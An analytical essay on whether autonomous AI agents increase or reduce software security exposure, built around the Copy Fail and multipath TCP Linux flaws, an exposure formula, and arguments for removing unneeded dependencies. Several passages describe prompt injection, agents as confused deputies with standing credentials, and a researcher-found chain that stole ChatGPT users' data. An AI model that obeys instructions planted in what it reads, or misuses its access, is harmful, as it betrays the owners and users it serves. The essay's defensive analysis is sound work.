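# Do autonomous AI agents increase or reduce the security exposure of software systems?

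## What security exposure is and how an agent can change it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as editing code or running commands. Companies and open-source projects now use agents to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to do something the software's owner did not allow. Agents also write patches (code changes meant to remove a vulnerability), install updates and manage servers. These uses make a system safer if they reduce its exposure, which is the expected number of successful attacks or damaging incidents in a year, given its vulnerabilities, how long they stay open and what runs in the system. An agent can reduce exposure by fixing vulnerabilities sooner. It can also increase exposure, because it is one more program with access to the system, and nobody can fully inspect how it works.

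### The dispute among practitioners

In November 2025, security practitioners argued about this on the mailing list Dailydave. In *Defense*, Dave Aitel (2025) asked how anyone could raise the standard of defence at all. He suspected that patching would not solve the problem and that few organisations could make a difference. Even converting every Linux program to Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, would make sense only if some team could then maintain the result, which he doubted. He asked whether developers might have to rebuild the whole way they make software, with a language model as the intermediary for everything. Several people who replied resisted this idea.

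In the same thread, Conan Dooley (2025) argued that organisations should reduce the amount of software they have to defend by cutting complexity, duplication and scope. Developers should agree on standard libraries and frameworks, and skilled staff should check every claim that something cannot be done within them. Anyone who adds complexity should have to show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Dooley held that an organisation must do all this before it can compare how fast its infrastructure grows with how fast its security staff can evaluate it. The advice resembles an old design principle, economy of mechanism, which holds that a protection design should be as simple and small as possible.

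Dooley argued that language models are complex and opaque, and that such systems always contain exploitable behaviour. He added that models let people with less expertise commit more code faster, which makes it harder for them to understand their own infrastructure. He ended by asking whether the model costs more to secure than the value it provides. That question is stronger than his argument from opacity, which rests on general experience; he cited no incident and did not estimate the size of the risk. Taken alone, the opacity argument would also count against operating systems and web browsers, which are complex and full of exploitable behaviour but which people run anyway because they are worth it.

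The security writer Bruce Schneier has set out the hopeful case at greater length. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, started from the attackers. Agents could already carry out whole attacks, they wrote, and defenders could no longer assume that they would have time to patch once a vulnerability became known. They then sketched what defenders might do with the same technology:

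- individual researchers use agents to find flaws faster;
- large organisations run that search as a routine operation;
- developers build discovery and repair into their pipelines, so that flaws disappear before release;
- organisations have agents patch even the software they bought, without waiting for the vendor, in what the essay calls a self-healing network.

The three authors called all of this speculation. They also noted that when customers patch a vendor's code themselves, questions arise about whether the patches are correct and who is liable for them.

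In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (CSO, 2026), Schneier deliberately took an optimistic view. He reasoned that finding a flaw helps the defender more than the attacker, because once the flaw is patched, attackers can never use it again. If agents that find and patch flaws become an ordinary part of development, new software could ship without any easily findable vulnerabilities, which would give its defenders the advantage. He was less sure about legacy software, the older code still running in industrial plants and cheap connected devices. Much of it has no security team, and some of it cannot be patched. He also doubted that AI systems would patch flaws as easily as they find them, since patching requires wider testing and understanding. He thought it unclear whether anyone would ever solve prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has placed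 in text it reads.

That last doubt is more or less Dooley's objection. The two men disagree less about which effects exist than about which will be larger.

Part of the hopeful case has since gained support. ISRG, the non-profit organisation behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, wrote in 2026 that vulnerability reports from language models were mostly worthless a year earlier but now usually point to a real bug, though the stated severity is often wrong. According to a passage that LWN (2026), a Linux news site, carried in April, attackers can spend months of expert effort on a single bug and profit from it as long as people can find bugs that machines cannot, but they gradually lose this advantage if machines can easily find every kind of bug. This holds only for defenders who install the resulting fixes. ISRG left open whether attackers or defenders would gain overall.

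### One vulnerability from its origin to its repair

Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that became public in April 2026, shows how many steps there are between finding a bug and getting rid of it. The kernel is the core of the operating system and belongs to the trusted computing base, the components that must all work correctly for a system to be secure. Copy Fail let any ordinary user of an affected machine gain administrator control of it.

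*Copy Fail* (Juno Im, 2026) traces the flaw to three separate changes. In 2011 kernel developers added a cryptographic routine that used its caller's output memory as scratch space. This was harmless because only other parts of the kernel called it. In 2015 they opened cryptographic functions of this type to ordinary programs, which enlarged the kernel's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an outsider can send something into a system or get something out of it. A 2017 optimisation made input and output share memory, so the scratch writes could land in the kernel's cached copies of files. Im considers each change reasonable in isolation, but nobody connected them.

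The exposure window is the time during which an attacker could use a vulnerability against a given system, and it ends when a correct fix is in place. For Copy Fail, the window opened when a machine first ran a kernel containing the 2017 change, which on many servers was years before anyone is known to have noticed the vulnerability.

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, suspected that this part of the kernel was under-explored. He gave Xint Code, the company's AI scanning tool, a short prompt with his key observation, and after about an hour the scan listed Copy Fail as its most severe result. The bug is beyond doubt, but the one-hour figure is the vendor's and comes from Im's account, which also promotes the tool. Theori then wrote an exploit, a script of 732 bytes. An exploit is a working method or program that makes use of a vulnerability. A proof of concept, which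 is what many people called the script, is weaker because it only shows that a vulnerability is real, often with an input that crashes the program.

Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. The team sorts incoming reports and brings in the relevant maintainer, the person who decides what goes into a software project and answers reports about it. Developers had proposed patches by 25 March and committed them to the main source code on 1 April, nine days after the report.

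A patch in the source code protects people only once it reaches a version they run. The flaw received its CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, on 22 April, and Theori published the details and the exploit on 29 April. That same day, Sam James (2026) pointed out in *CVE-2026-31431*, a thread on the oss-security mailing list, that the affected kernels older than version 6.18 still had no fix. Im had demonstrated the exploit on four systems, and two of them, from Red Hat and SUSE, ran version 6.12.

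Nobody had hurried to respond to the Copy Fail flaw. In *CVE-2026-31431*, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, writing as Greg KH (2026), said that the severity score his team had given the flaw was the signal. His correspondent, Solar Designer, replied that the team had issued 168 scores on the same Saturday, ranging from 7.1 to 9.8, and that Copy Fail's 7.8 did not stand out. Greg KH added that the team's rules forbid it to warn anyone ahead of time, and that its advice for decades has been to update to the latest release. In a related thread, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), a participant asked about the original report six weeks later could not remember it, because hundreds, if not thousands, of reports had come in since.

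The last part of the exposure window depends on whoever runs the machine. On the day of disclosure, Ubuntu, a widely used Linux distribution, released a stopgap that disabled the faulty module, and fixed kernels followed (Luci Stanescu, 2026, *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*). Ubuntu's standard updater installs security fixes automatically within 24 hours of their release. But a new kernel takes effect only after a restart, so a machine whose administrator relied on the fixed kernel stayed exposed until it restarted.

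Attacks began before that. A notice by the university UCLA (2026) relayed reports of attacks on 30 April. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to KEV, its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, according to Alan Coopersmith (2026) on the oss-security mailing list. The entry, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) reproduces, set 15 May as the due date.

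Both sides of the Dailydave dispute can cite this case. Schneier can point out that an AI tool flagged the flaw in an hour after people had missed it for almost nine years. Dooley can point out that the flaw arose from an interaction between features, one of them an optimisation that brought no benefit according to the patch that removed it, and that the stopgap was to remove the module.

Faster patch-writing could have saved at most nine days, the time it took to write and merge the patch. Disclosure came 28 days later, and the fix then had to be packaged and installed, and systems restarted. During those 28 days the fix was in public source code, where a careful reader could have used it to find the flaw. Schneier, Adkins and Evron mention a research team that quickly reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information, so the risk is more than theoretical, although Im's timeline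 records no such attack on Copy Fail.

### Three placements of an agent

"Using an agent" can mean quite different arrangements, and several of the arguments above apply to only one of them.

A *proposing agent* looks for flaws and drafts patches or tests, and a person reviews each change before it takes effect. Chris Anley (2025), another participant in the Dailydave thread, favoured roughly this. He thought using an intermediary for everything was dubious, and compared it to accelerating downhill when one should brake. But he thought models could usefully generate compulsory tests, detect known bad patterns, search for variants of known flaws, and always push towards less code. Alfonso De Gregorio (2025) agreed that people have good reasons for wanting humans in the loop, but argued that reviewers become the bottleneck because skills will not grow faster than the attack surface.

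Review can also fail. When a participant on another list urged people who find flaws with AI to include an AI-written patch, Brian May (2026) warned in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that simple patches that look good can hide serious security problems. His example was a 2006 change to Debian's version of the cryptographic library OpenSSL, a human mistake that made the keys the library generated guessable. Dooley's worry about inexperienced people committing more code also applies here, because the reviewer is the only check on that code before it enters the product.

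A *merging agent* changes code or installs updates without waiting for anyone's approval. In the ambitious version that Dean Pierce (2025) described to the Dailydave list, bounties pay for fixes, updates go out within minutes, and an AI on each device judges whether an update has enough support to apply yet. The AI might wait thirty minutes in case somebody finds something odd. This is a very short cooldown, a fixed waiting time between the release of a new package version and its installation. A merging agent can shorten the exposure window by days. It can also deploy a wrong patch that no one has reviewed, and it gives a fast route to supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or tools they install and trust. The doubts about patch correctness in Schneier's essays mostly concern merging agents.

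An *operating agent* manages a running system and has standing access to it, so it can read logs, change settings and restart services at any hour. Anley's sharpest warnings were about this kind of agent. He feared "confused deputies" (programs that an outsider can trick into misusing their authority), administrator agents whose credentials never expire, and services that connect separate parts of a network and so let attackers cross between them. The usual remedy is least privilege, which gives each program and user only the access their task needs. An agent with an administrator's powers is part of the trusted computing base. Dooley's point about opacity matters most here, because an attacker who exploits the model's behaviour could use those powers.

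Copy Fail complicates the trade-off. A reboot finally ended the exposure, and rebooting is an operator's act, so a proposing agent could have written a perfect patch on the first day and left every machine as exposed as before. But installing a kernel package and restarting a server on schedule don't require a language model. Stanescu's automatic updater is ordinary software. Anyone considering a merging or operating agent should compare it with such software as well as with a slow human administrator.

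### A formula for exposure

A simple formula keeps these effects apart:

R = n × h × w + a

- R is the exposure, in expected incidents a year.
- n is the number of vulnerabilities relevant to the system that arise in a year.
- h is the chance, on any one day, that somebody exploits such a vulnerability against this system while it is open.
- w is the mean number of days that a vulnerability stays open.
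- a is the expected number of incidents a year that the agent causes, or that attackers cause through it.

Without an agent, a is zero.

The product h × w is a good approximation only when it is small. If each day carries the same independent chance h, the exact probability of at least one exploitation in w days is 1 − (1 − h)^w. With h = 0.01 and w = 10, the exact probability is 0.096 and the product is 0.10. With w = 100, the exact probability is 0.63, but the product is 1.

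The true total is the sum of each vulnerability's own h times its own w. Multiplying the two averages gives the same answer only if dangerous flaws stay open about as long as harmless ones. Exposure is higher than the formula indicates when an owner's worst flaws are in equipment that cannot take patches, and lower when the owner repairs the most dangerous flaws first. In June, CISA (2026) directed US federal agencies to repair in that order, fixing high-risk vulnerabilities rapidly and deferring the rest.

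h also changes over a vulnerability's life. Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, drew the "window of exposure" as a curve that rises when people discover a flaw, again when they announce it, and steeply when someone publishes an automatic attack tool, then falls as owners install the patch. A defender wants to shrink the area under that curve, which h × w approximates as a rectangle. The approximation works if h and w cover the same days. For Copy Fail, one can count from 2017 with a tiny average h, or from 29 April 2026 with a large one. Multiplying the full nine years by the chance of attack in May 2026 would greatly overstate the exposure.

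The curve also shows that finding a flaw does not by itself reduce anyone's exposure. Publishing Copy Fail, a flaw found with AI assistance, raised h for every machine that did not yet have the fix. Owners benefited only later, once they installed the fix, unless one assumes that attackers were about to find the flaw anyway.

The positions in the dispute concern different terms. Aitel doubts that lowering w through patching can keep up with n. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* raised an earlier, empirical form of this doubt. Using vulnerability data from the early 2000s, it could not exclude the possibility that the rate of discovery in a given piece of software stays constant over long periods. If it does, each repair leaves about as many flaws to find as before. Better discovery tools might change that result, since a model can search a whole codebase in a way that people in 2002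 could not, but anyone who claims that the stock of flaws is running down has to show it. Brad Arkin, interviewed by James Wilson (2026) in *What to do 'til the bugpocalypse gets here*, drew a practical lesson close to Aitel's. He thought the industry focused too much on fixing single bugs and too little on removing whole classes of them, which would lower n directly.

Dooley's points concern n and a. Cutting scope lowers n, letting inexperienced people commit more code raises it, and the model's own exploitable behaviour is a. In these terms, he closes by asking whether the agent reduces n × h × w by more than the a it adds plus the cost of securing the agent. Anley illustrated how large n can get. He wrote that everything has about 40 dependencies (outside code that a program needs), and that each of those has about 40 more. That makes about 1,600 transitive dependencies (those brought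 in by other dependencies) at the second level alone. In 2024, a new CVE appeared every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year. Only the CVEs that matter to the system in question count towards n, but n also includes flaws that never get a CVE.

In CSO, Schneier is optimistic that agents would reduce *n* for new software, by removing flaws before release, and *w* for everything else. He has reservations about legacy systems because *w* has no upper limit when a flaw is never patched. Prompt injection is part of *a*. The alarming half of Schneier, Adkins and Evron's essay is about *h*, which rises as attackers adopt agents. Wilson judged in July 2026 that attackers did not yet seem able to use the models' full capabilities, so much of that rise may be still to come.

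An owner who declines to use an agent still faces the increase in h, so last year's record is a poor baseline. The fair comparison is between the same system with and without the agent in the same year, facing the same attackers. Because n, h and w are multiplied together, halving n also halves the damage that a rising h can do, without adding to a. A small system with few dependencies and prompt automatic updates already has a low n × h × w, so an agent can improve little there. An operating agent with an administrator's credentials would still bring nearly the same a to that system as to any other.

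## Removing unneeded dependencies and interactions first

An owner can lower n, the number of relevant vulnerabilities that arise in a year, by removing code and switching off features that the system does not need. This does not require an agent or depend on patching flaws before attackers exploit them. Removed code needs no patches, and outsiders cannot attack a feature that is switched off. But someone has to know what the system needs, and a replacement for a removed part can be worse than the original.

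### The principles of 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave this idea its standard form as economy of mechanism, the best known of its eight design principles. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that normal use does not reveal errors that open improper routes to data, because ordinary users never try those routes. A system can run well for years with such a hole, as Linux did with Copy Fail. Finding the hole takes line-by-line inspection, which people can manage only if the design is small. Saltzer later shortened the principle to "The less there is, the more likely you will get it right", in a list reproduced in LibreTexts' *Computer System Design Principles*. AI scanning tools weaken the argument about inspection somewhat, because they can get through far more code than a person can.

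AI agents have less effect on the reasons for two of the other principles, least common mechanism and least privilege. Least common mechanism tells designers to minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that every shared mechanism is a possible route for information from one user to another, and that its designer has to convince every user that it is safe. They warned particularly about shared variables, and Copy Fail's old scratch writes became a vulnerability because of shared memory. Least privilege mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can affect one another.

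Interactions between components require work even when nothing goes wrong. According to InformIT's *Design Principles for Security Mechanisms*, a textbook chapter, components that interact less need fewer checks on the data they pass to each other. Its example is the mail program sendmail, where administrators compiled the readable configuration file into a binary one for convenience and created three interfaces by doing so.

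The term "trusted computing base" came into use a few years after 1975 with the Orange Book, a US government standard for evaluating computer security. Its central observation, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, was that making a small trusted base trustworthy is easier than strengthening a large one. The trusted base is different from the attack surface. A web server's page parser takes input from anyone, so it is attack surface even if it runs with hardly any privileges. The kernel's memory manager takes no input directly from outsiders, but it is part of the trusted base because every program on the machine depends on it.

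### Measuring what an outsider can reach

*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) gives a way to calculate a system's attack surface. It counts three types of resource that an attacker can use: methods (code that takes input from outside or sends output there), channels such as network connections, and data items such as files that outsiders can influence. Each resource's weight is the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort of getting to it. For methods, the metric estimates damage from the privileges with which the code runs, and effort from the access rights a caller needs. The result is three numbers, the total weight for each type of resource.

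Suppose a method runs as administrator and has a damage score of 5 (the scores here are invented). If anyone on the internet can call it, its effort score is 1 and it adds 5 ÷ 1 = 5 to the total. If only a logged-in administrator can call it, its effort score is 4 and it adds 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. Deleting the method reduces its contribution to 0.

The measure is most useful for comparing two versions or configurations of similar software. It does not depend on whether the reachable code is faulty, so a program with a small surface can still be more dangerous if its code is careless. It also covers only the software. whmurray (2025) pointed out in *Attack Surface Managment* that an organisation's surface includes applications people rarely or never use, orphaned data and servers, and privileges so broad that one user's click can compromise the whole enterprise.

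### When attacks get cheaper

The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, quoted on the blog Unmitigated Risk, argued in 2026 that if AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit vulnerabilities, excess attack surface becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. Defenders should therefore put shrinking the attack surface and the trusted computing base first. The blog's writer agreed, adding that none of the principles are new, but that organisations which had treated oversized systems as something to clean up within five years now had more like six months.

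Removing unneeded parts saves more when h, the daily chance of exploitation in the formula, rises. Suppose a system has an expected 0.02 incidents a year through parts it needs and 0.03 through parts it does not. If h rises tenfold, these become 0.2 and 0.3. At an assumed cost of $100,000 per incident, removing the unneeded parts then saves $30,000 a year instead of $3,000. The cost of removing them stays the same, so a clean-up that was not worth a month of an engineer's time can become worth it.

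The size of the factor is uncertain, but one figure falls within Dai Zovi's range. Hackaday, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI ran an automated pipeline on the Linux kernel in October 2026 and obtained 948 working exploits that give an ordinary account administrator privileges, for roughly $1,279 each. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for one such exploit, about 16 times as much. However, a prize doesn't measure what an exploit costs to develop, and OpenAI used an unreleased model that attackers presumably do not have.

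Removal has an advantage over patching because it works against flaws nobody has found yet and keeps working without anyone having to act quickly. Dai Zovi's multiplier does not by itself put removal ahead, because if h rises tenfold, halving the time a flaw stays open also reduces exposure by ten times as much as before.

### Dependencies and paths in numbers

Suppose each package a program depends on has a 0.05% chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others. Both assumptions are invented for the example. With N packages, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is 1 − 0.9995^N, which is about 1% for 20 packages and about 39% for 1,000. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, brings in around 267 packages by the count in Pointers Gone Wild's *Dependencies are a Liability*, so the chance would be about 12.5%.

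Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions, because one person often controls many packages. Suppose instead that 100 people maintain ten of the 1,000 packages each, and that an attacker has a 0.05% chance of taking over any given person's account. The chance of at least one compromise then falls to about 5%, but each compromise affects ten packages at once. A compromise also matters only if it reaches the program, and owners who wait a few days before installing new versions will avoid some of the compromised ones.

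The number of possible connections in a system grows faster than the number of components. Ten components have 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, counting data flow from A to B separately from B to A. If the designers connected only 12 of these pairs, a reviewer has 12 direct flows to consider. An agent with read and write access to all ten components can open a path for any of the other 78 pairs, for example by reading a customer's message in one component and writing to another.

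An agent shared by several components is a common mechanism in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, and an unusually general one, since the text it reads can change what it does next. If an agent can read from r components and write to s, and b components appear in both lists, it can connect r × s − b ordered pairs of different components. In a system of ten components, an agent that can read from and write to all of them can connect 100 − 10 = 90 pairs. If it can write to only one, it can connect 9. Most of these paths will never carry an attack, but nobody designed them, so nobody has written checks for what passes along them.

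### Multipath TCP, a default that few servers needed

In the autumn of 2026, Linux administrators saw the harm an unneeded default can do. Multipath TCP extends TCP, the protocol that carries most internet connections, so that one connection can use several network paths at once, such as wifi and mobile data. Few administrators deliberately choose it for a server.

The flaw, CVE-2026-98432, was in code that the kernel uses to set up every TCP connection over IPv4. A client opens a connection with a SYN packet, which may carry optional header fields called IPv4 options. The kernel stores these options while the connection is half open. When the connection completes, it passes them on without copying them, and then frees the memory. If the client has meanwhile resent the SYN, another processor core may still be reading that memory to answer it. An attacker who gets their own data into the freed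 memory in time can influence what the kernel does next. A failed attempt spoils only one connection, so the attacker can keep trying.

The faulty code had been in Linux since version 4.4, released in January 2016. Developers committed a fix on 5 October 2026 and the CVE appeared on 15 October, according to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-98432*. The fix changed four lines to make the kernel wait for every reader to finish before it frees the memory. LWN's *Remote code execution on Linux systems with multipath TCP* describes a report on the flaw that the AI company Anthropic published on 27 October. Anthropic's model Claude had written an exploit that gained full control of a Linux server over the network without logging in, if a program on the server was listening for multipath connections.

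Many servers met that condition because two defaults combined. Debian's kernels enable multipath TCP, and programs written in Go 1.24 or later listen for multipath connections whenever the kernel allows it. Hackaday reported that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had found about 2.1 million servers that accepted multipath connections on the standard port for encrypted web traffic, though some may already have had the fix. Until the Go security team issued a warning on 29 October, many administrators may not have known the feature was in use. Another of Saltzer's one-line principles in LibreTexts is that defaults should be safe because most users will not change them.

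TecnoAndroid's *Kernel Linux, falla critica* reports that the kernel's security team scored the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat scored it 5.9 because an attacker has to win a difficult race condition. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* notes that the exploit took 53 minutes even in the laboratory. Hackaday had seen no mass exploitation, though Hutchins had already noticed scans that seemed to be looking for vulnerable servers.

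Administrators could disable multipath TCP on the day of Anthropic's report. Red Hat released fixed kernels on 1 November, when Ubuntu's fixes for its long-term releases were still in testing. But Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432* cautioned, as many other notices did not, that the flaw is not specific to multipath TCP and that the advice to disable it rested entirely on the one known exploit. TecAdmin likewise warned that a server without multipath listeners could still crash. Red Hat and the distribution AlmaLinux published firewall rules that drop TCP packets carrying IPv4 options, an older and more obscure feature than multipath TCP. Blocking this unneeded feature was better targeted than disabling multipath TCP, because the attack needs IPv4 options and hardly any legitimate traffic uses them.

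An earlier flaw strengthens the case for having switched off multipath TCP anyway. In April, OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-31669* (2026) recorded a separate flaw in multipath TCP's own code, also with a score of 9.8. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31669* lists a crash or execution of an attacker's code as possible results. An owner who had disabled the feature before April just because nobody used it avoided both that flaw and, six months later, the only known remote exploit of the new one.

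Less than a month after Anthropic's disclosure, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published NoisyTCP, a flaw in the handling of ordinary TCP connections that lets a stranger crash a server. Disabling multipath TCP does not prevent the attack, and owners cannot disable TCP itself because web servers need it. Cybernews' *Hackers can crash millions of Nginx, Apache, SSH servers* reported that common web servers were vulnerable in their default configuration. One workaround was to turn off SYN cookies, but according to iTnews' *Kernel-crashing NoisyTCP bug sat in Linux for 11 years*, these protect servers against floods of connection requests, so turning them off makes such floods more dangerous. For flaws like this one, an owner has to wait for the patch, install it and restart the server.

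### How to find and remove what is not needed

The procedure has four steps, and the multipath case shows how each can go wrong.

1. List what is there. For a program, the lockfile records the exact version of every package, including the transitive ones. For a server, list the services that accept connections, the loaded kernel modules, the accounts and what each account may do. Take the list from the running machine, because configuration files show only what somebody chose. The command `ss -Mlnp` shows which programs are listening for multipath connections, including ones whose administrators never asked for that.

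2. Test for use. Search the code for calls to the package, watch the logs, then disable the part on a copy of the system and run the tests. The period of observation matters. If a job runs once a month, a week of watching will miss it about three times in four.

3. Remove the part, or disable it if removal is impossible. Removal is sturdier, because an update or another program can switch a disabled feature back on. Check that the change has taken effect. Setting `net.mptcp.enabled=0` leaves existing listeners open until someone restarts the services that own them.

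4. Recheck after every update, and at fixed intervals. Go's developers changed their default in version 1.24, so a server that had no multipath listeners one month could have several the next, with no decision by its owner. Programs also add things themselves. One user found that opening Postman, a tool for testing web interfaces, had silently installed a Postman plugin for the coding agent Claude Code, along with a start-up instruction for coding agents and a remote connection.

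Keeping an unneeded component disabled after a flaw in it is patched also protects against related flaws in the same code. For Dirty Frag, another flaw that gave local users administrator powers, the University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* (2026) advised administrators on 8 May 2026 to disable three kernel modules that they did not need. Five days later, the university told them to keep the modules off even on patched kernels, because a variant called Fragnesia had been found.

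Some security firms now give this advice routinely. After flaws came to light in the Linux kernel's built-in file server, which shares files over the network with Windows and other machines, Sysdig suggested unloading it where nobody needs it. Sysdig also told administrators to set priorities by what they use rather than by severity scores, according to Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public*.

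### Does less code mean fewer vulnerabilities?

The data on dependencies fit the principle but do not quite test it. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. It found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, and that up to 40% of all packages depended on code with a publicly known vulnerability. These figures describe possible harm, because a program can include a vulnerable function and never call it, and the study did not count attacks.

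*Software Reuse Cuts Both Ways* (Gkortzis, Feitosa and Spinellis, 2021) examined 1,244 open-source projects and found a strong correlation between the number of dependencies and the number of vulnerabilities. Larger projects had more potential vulnerabilities in both their own code and the code they reused. The paper concluded that reuse is neither a cure for vulnerabilities nor a disaster. Larger projects do more, so they have more dependencies and more vulnerabilities. The correlation therefore doesn't show what happens when a developer drops a package and writes the function herself, which is the choice she faces.

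More people have worked on shared code than on anything a single developer is likely to write. A participant in the discussion of benhoyt's *Every dependency you add is a supply chain attack waiting to happen* argued that the risk of flaws grows with the length of the code, though probably at a lower rate per line in a package than in your own code. A package also carries the risk, whatever its length, that a future update will contain something bad. The participant thought that developers commonly assume the package's code is better than theirs and treat the update risk as zero.

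A few more invented numbers give a break-even point. Suppose your own code carries a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 per line, well-reviewed shared code carries a tenth of that, and the yearly risk of a bad update is still 0.05%. Writing the function yourself is then safer up to 0.0005 ÷ (0.00001 − 0.000001) ≈ 56 lines. A ten-line text function is well below that threshold, and a cryptographic library is far above it. The threshold rises if the package depends on other packages or contains a lot of code the program never uses. Copying a short piece of reviewed code also avoids the update risk, but fixes then arrive only if somebody watches for them.

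Another participant in that thread argued that home-made code at least makes systems differ, so one flaw does not affect them all. It also used to help each owner, because few attackers would study code that only one company ran. If searching a codebase for flaws with a model costs a few thousand dollars or less, obscurity protects a home-made replacement much less than it did, so the replacement itself has to be good.

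The longest argument in the thread was over what counts as a dependency. One side said that every program depends on outside code, since it needs at least an operating system, so safeguards against compromise are always necessary. The other side replied that "dependency" means a third-party library, and that developers who cut those never claimed to have removed the kernel. This narrower meaning is practical for choosing libraries but leaves out too much for estimating exposure, as the multipath case shows. A Go program with no third-party packages could be open to Anthropic's exploit, because the fault was in the kernel and the default that exposed programs to it was in Go's standard library.

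Choosing a leaner part does not guarantee safety either. In the flaw that its finder named *sshole, an attacker could log in to some Linux accounts that had no valid password by entering one of 257 to 1,024 characters. It arose from three reasonable decisions:

- In 2012, musl, a small replacement for the standard C library, began to return an asterisk when it failed to scramble a password, so that careless programs would not crash.
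- Weeks later musl's developers made it refuse passwords longer than 256 bytes, which could tie up the processor.
- In 2016 the remote-login program OpenSSH began scrambling passwords even for accounts without one, to hide which accounts exist.

Linux marks a locked account with an asterisk. Checking an overlong password failed and also returned an asterisk, so the two matched. Systems with the larger standard library or with PAM, an extra layer of login software, were safe. People choose musl partly because it is small, but here the smaller combination, musl without PAM, was the vulnerable one. Removing an unneeded feature could still help. Password login was on by default, but owners who used only cryptographic keys and had switched it off were not affected.

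Automated debloating tools cut unused code out of a finished program. Their main benefit is that any vulnerability in the deleted code is removed too, but their developers often measure success by counting gadgets. A gadget is a short piece of existing code that an attacker can chain with others to build an attack without injecting new code. *Is Less Really More?* (Brown and Pande, 2019) showed that debloating can remove a large share of a program's gadgets and leave the attacker just as able to build an exploit. In some cases the debloated program even contained useful gadgets that the original lacked. Brown and Pande proposed judging the quality of the remaining gadgets instead of their number, since the percentage of code or gadgets removed doesn't show how much the risk has fallen.

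A count of packages also doesn't show what each one contains. OpenAI's ChatGPT used a mathematics library, MathLive, to support graphs, and the library included an on-screen keyboard. Willison (2026) describes how the firm Parameter Labs found that untrusted code in a sealed-off part of the page could insert content into the main page by sending the keyboard a message. The researchers then got round the remaining restrictions through a YouTube address that ChatGPT allowed scripts from, and built a link that could steal the private data of any signed-in user who opened it. A dependency list would show MathLive as a single entry, so a developer would have to look inside the library to ask whether anyone needs the keyboard.

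Reducing a service also leaves the problem, raised in Unmitigated Risk, of verifying that the reduced version is the one actually running. An attacker who replaces a tiny signing service with a tiny lookalike gains the same access as before the reduction. Unmitigated Risk proposes using hardware to attest to the running code, which adds mechanism again, but of a kind that outsiders can check.

### Whether agents shrink or enlarge a system

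An agent can write a ten-line function that saves a developer from importing a package, but it can also add packages and features that nobody needed. Early figures suggest that agents rarely add dependencies to existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to public projects. Only 1.3% of them added a new dependency, and three quarters of those additions specified a version. However, many proposed changes are small repairs that give an agent little reason to add anything, so the 1.3% figure is weak evidence about programs that agents write from scratch.

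*Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates* (Singla et al., 2026) compared 117,062 dependency changes by agents and by people. Agents picked a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix, since 36.8% of them required moving to a new major version, against 12.9% for people. The agents' changes added a net 98 known vulnerabilities, while the people's changes removed a net 1,316. Part of that last gap is probably because people may more often have been updating packages to fix something. An automatic check against a vulnerability database before merging would catch most of these choices without a language model.

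Models sometimes also name packages that do not exist. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of code. At least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were invented, and 21.7% of those named by open models. When the researchers repeated a prompt ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. An attacker can therefore find out which names a model tends to invent, register one and publish malicious code under it. The models are now a few generations old, and current rates may well be lower. An agent that tries to install a package nobody has registered will also get an error and can correct itself, but it won't get that error once an attacker has registered the name.

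The dependency count should also include the agent's own software. *Dependencies are a Liability* cites the hundreds of packages that a coding agent probably brings along as a reason for hesitating to install one. Every plugin adds more, and as the Postman episode shows, other programs may install plugins unasked. If a developer uses an agent to remove five packages from a product, but the agent adds 267 to her machine, the product has fewer dependencies but is built on a machine with more packages. This can be worthwhile if the agent runs somewhere isolated from the build.

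The most ambitious way to remove vulnerabilities with agents is to rewrite a whole program, usually from C to Rust, which is meant to remove a whole class of flaw instead of single ones. By November 2026, several people had used agents to produce Rust versions of curl, a program and library for transferring data that many other programs depend on. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, objected in a post that Willison quotes. The agents had turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. In the just over three weeks this took, the curl project had merged over 300 changes, including just over 200 bug fixes and repairs to a few vulnerabilities. None of the Rust versions had those fixes, and Stenberg expected another 200 within a month and asked whether the Rust versions would keep up.

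The line counts are the weaker part of his objection, because lines of C and lines of Rust are not comparable, and a longer program in a safer language may have fewer flaws. Some of the 200 fixes may also be for errors that Rust prevents. But translation carries over logic errors, and someone has to keep fixing them in every copy. Agents might do that too, by translating each new change, but the rewrite would then depend permanently on the original project and on a translation step that can go wrong.

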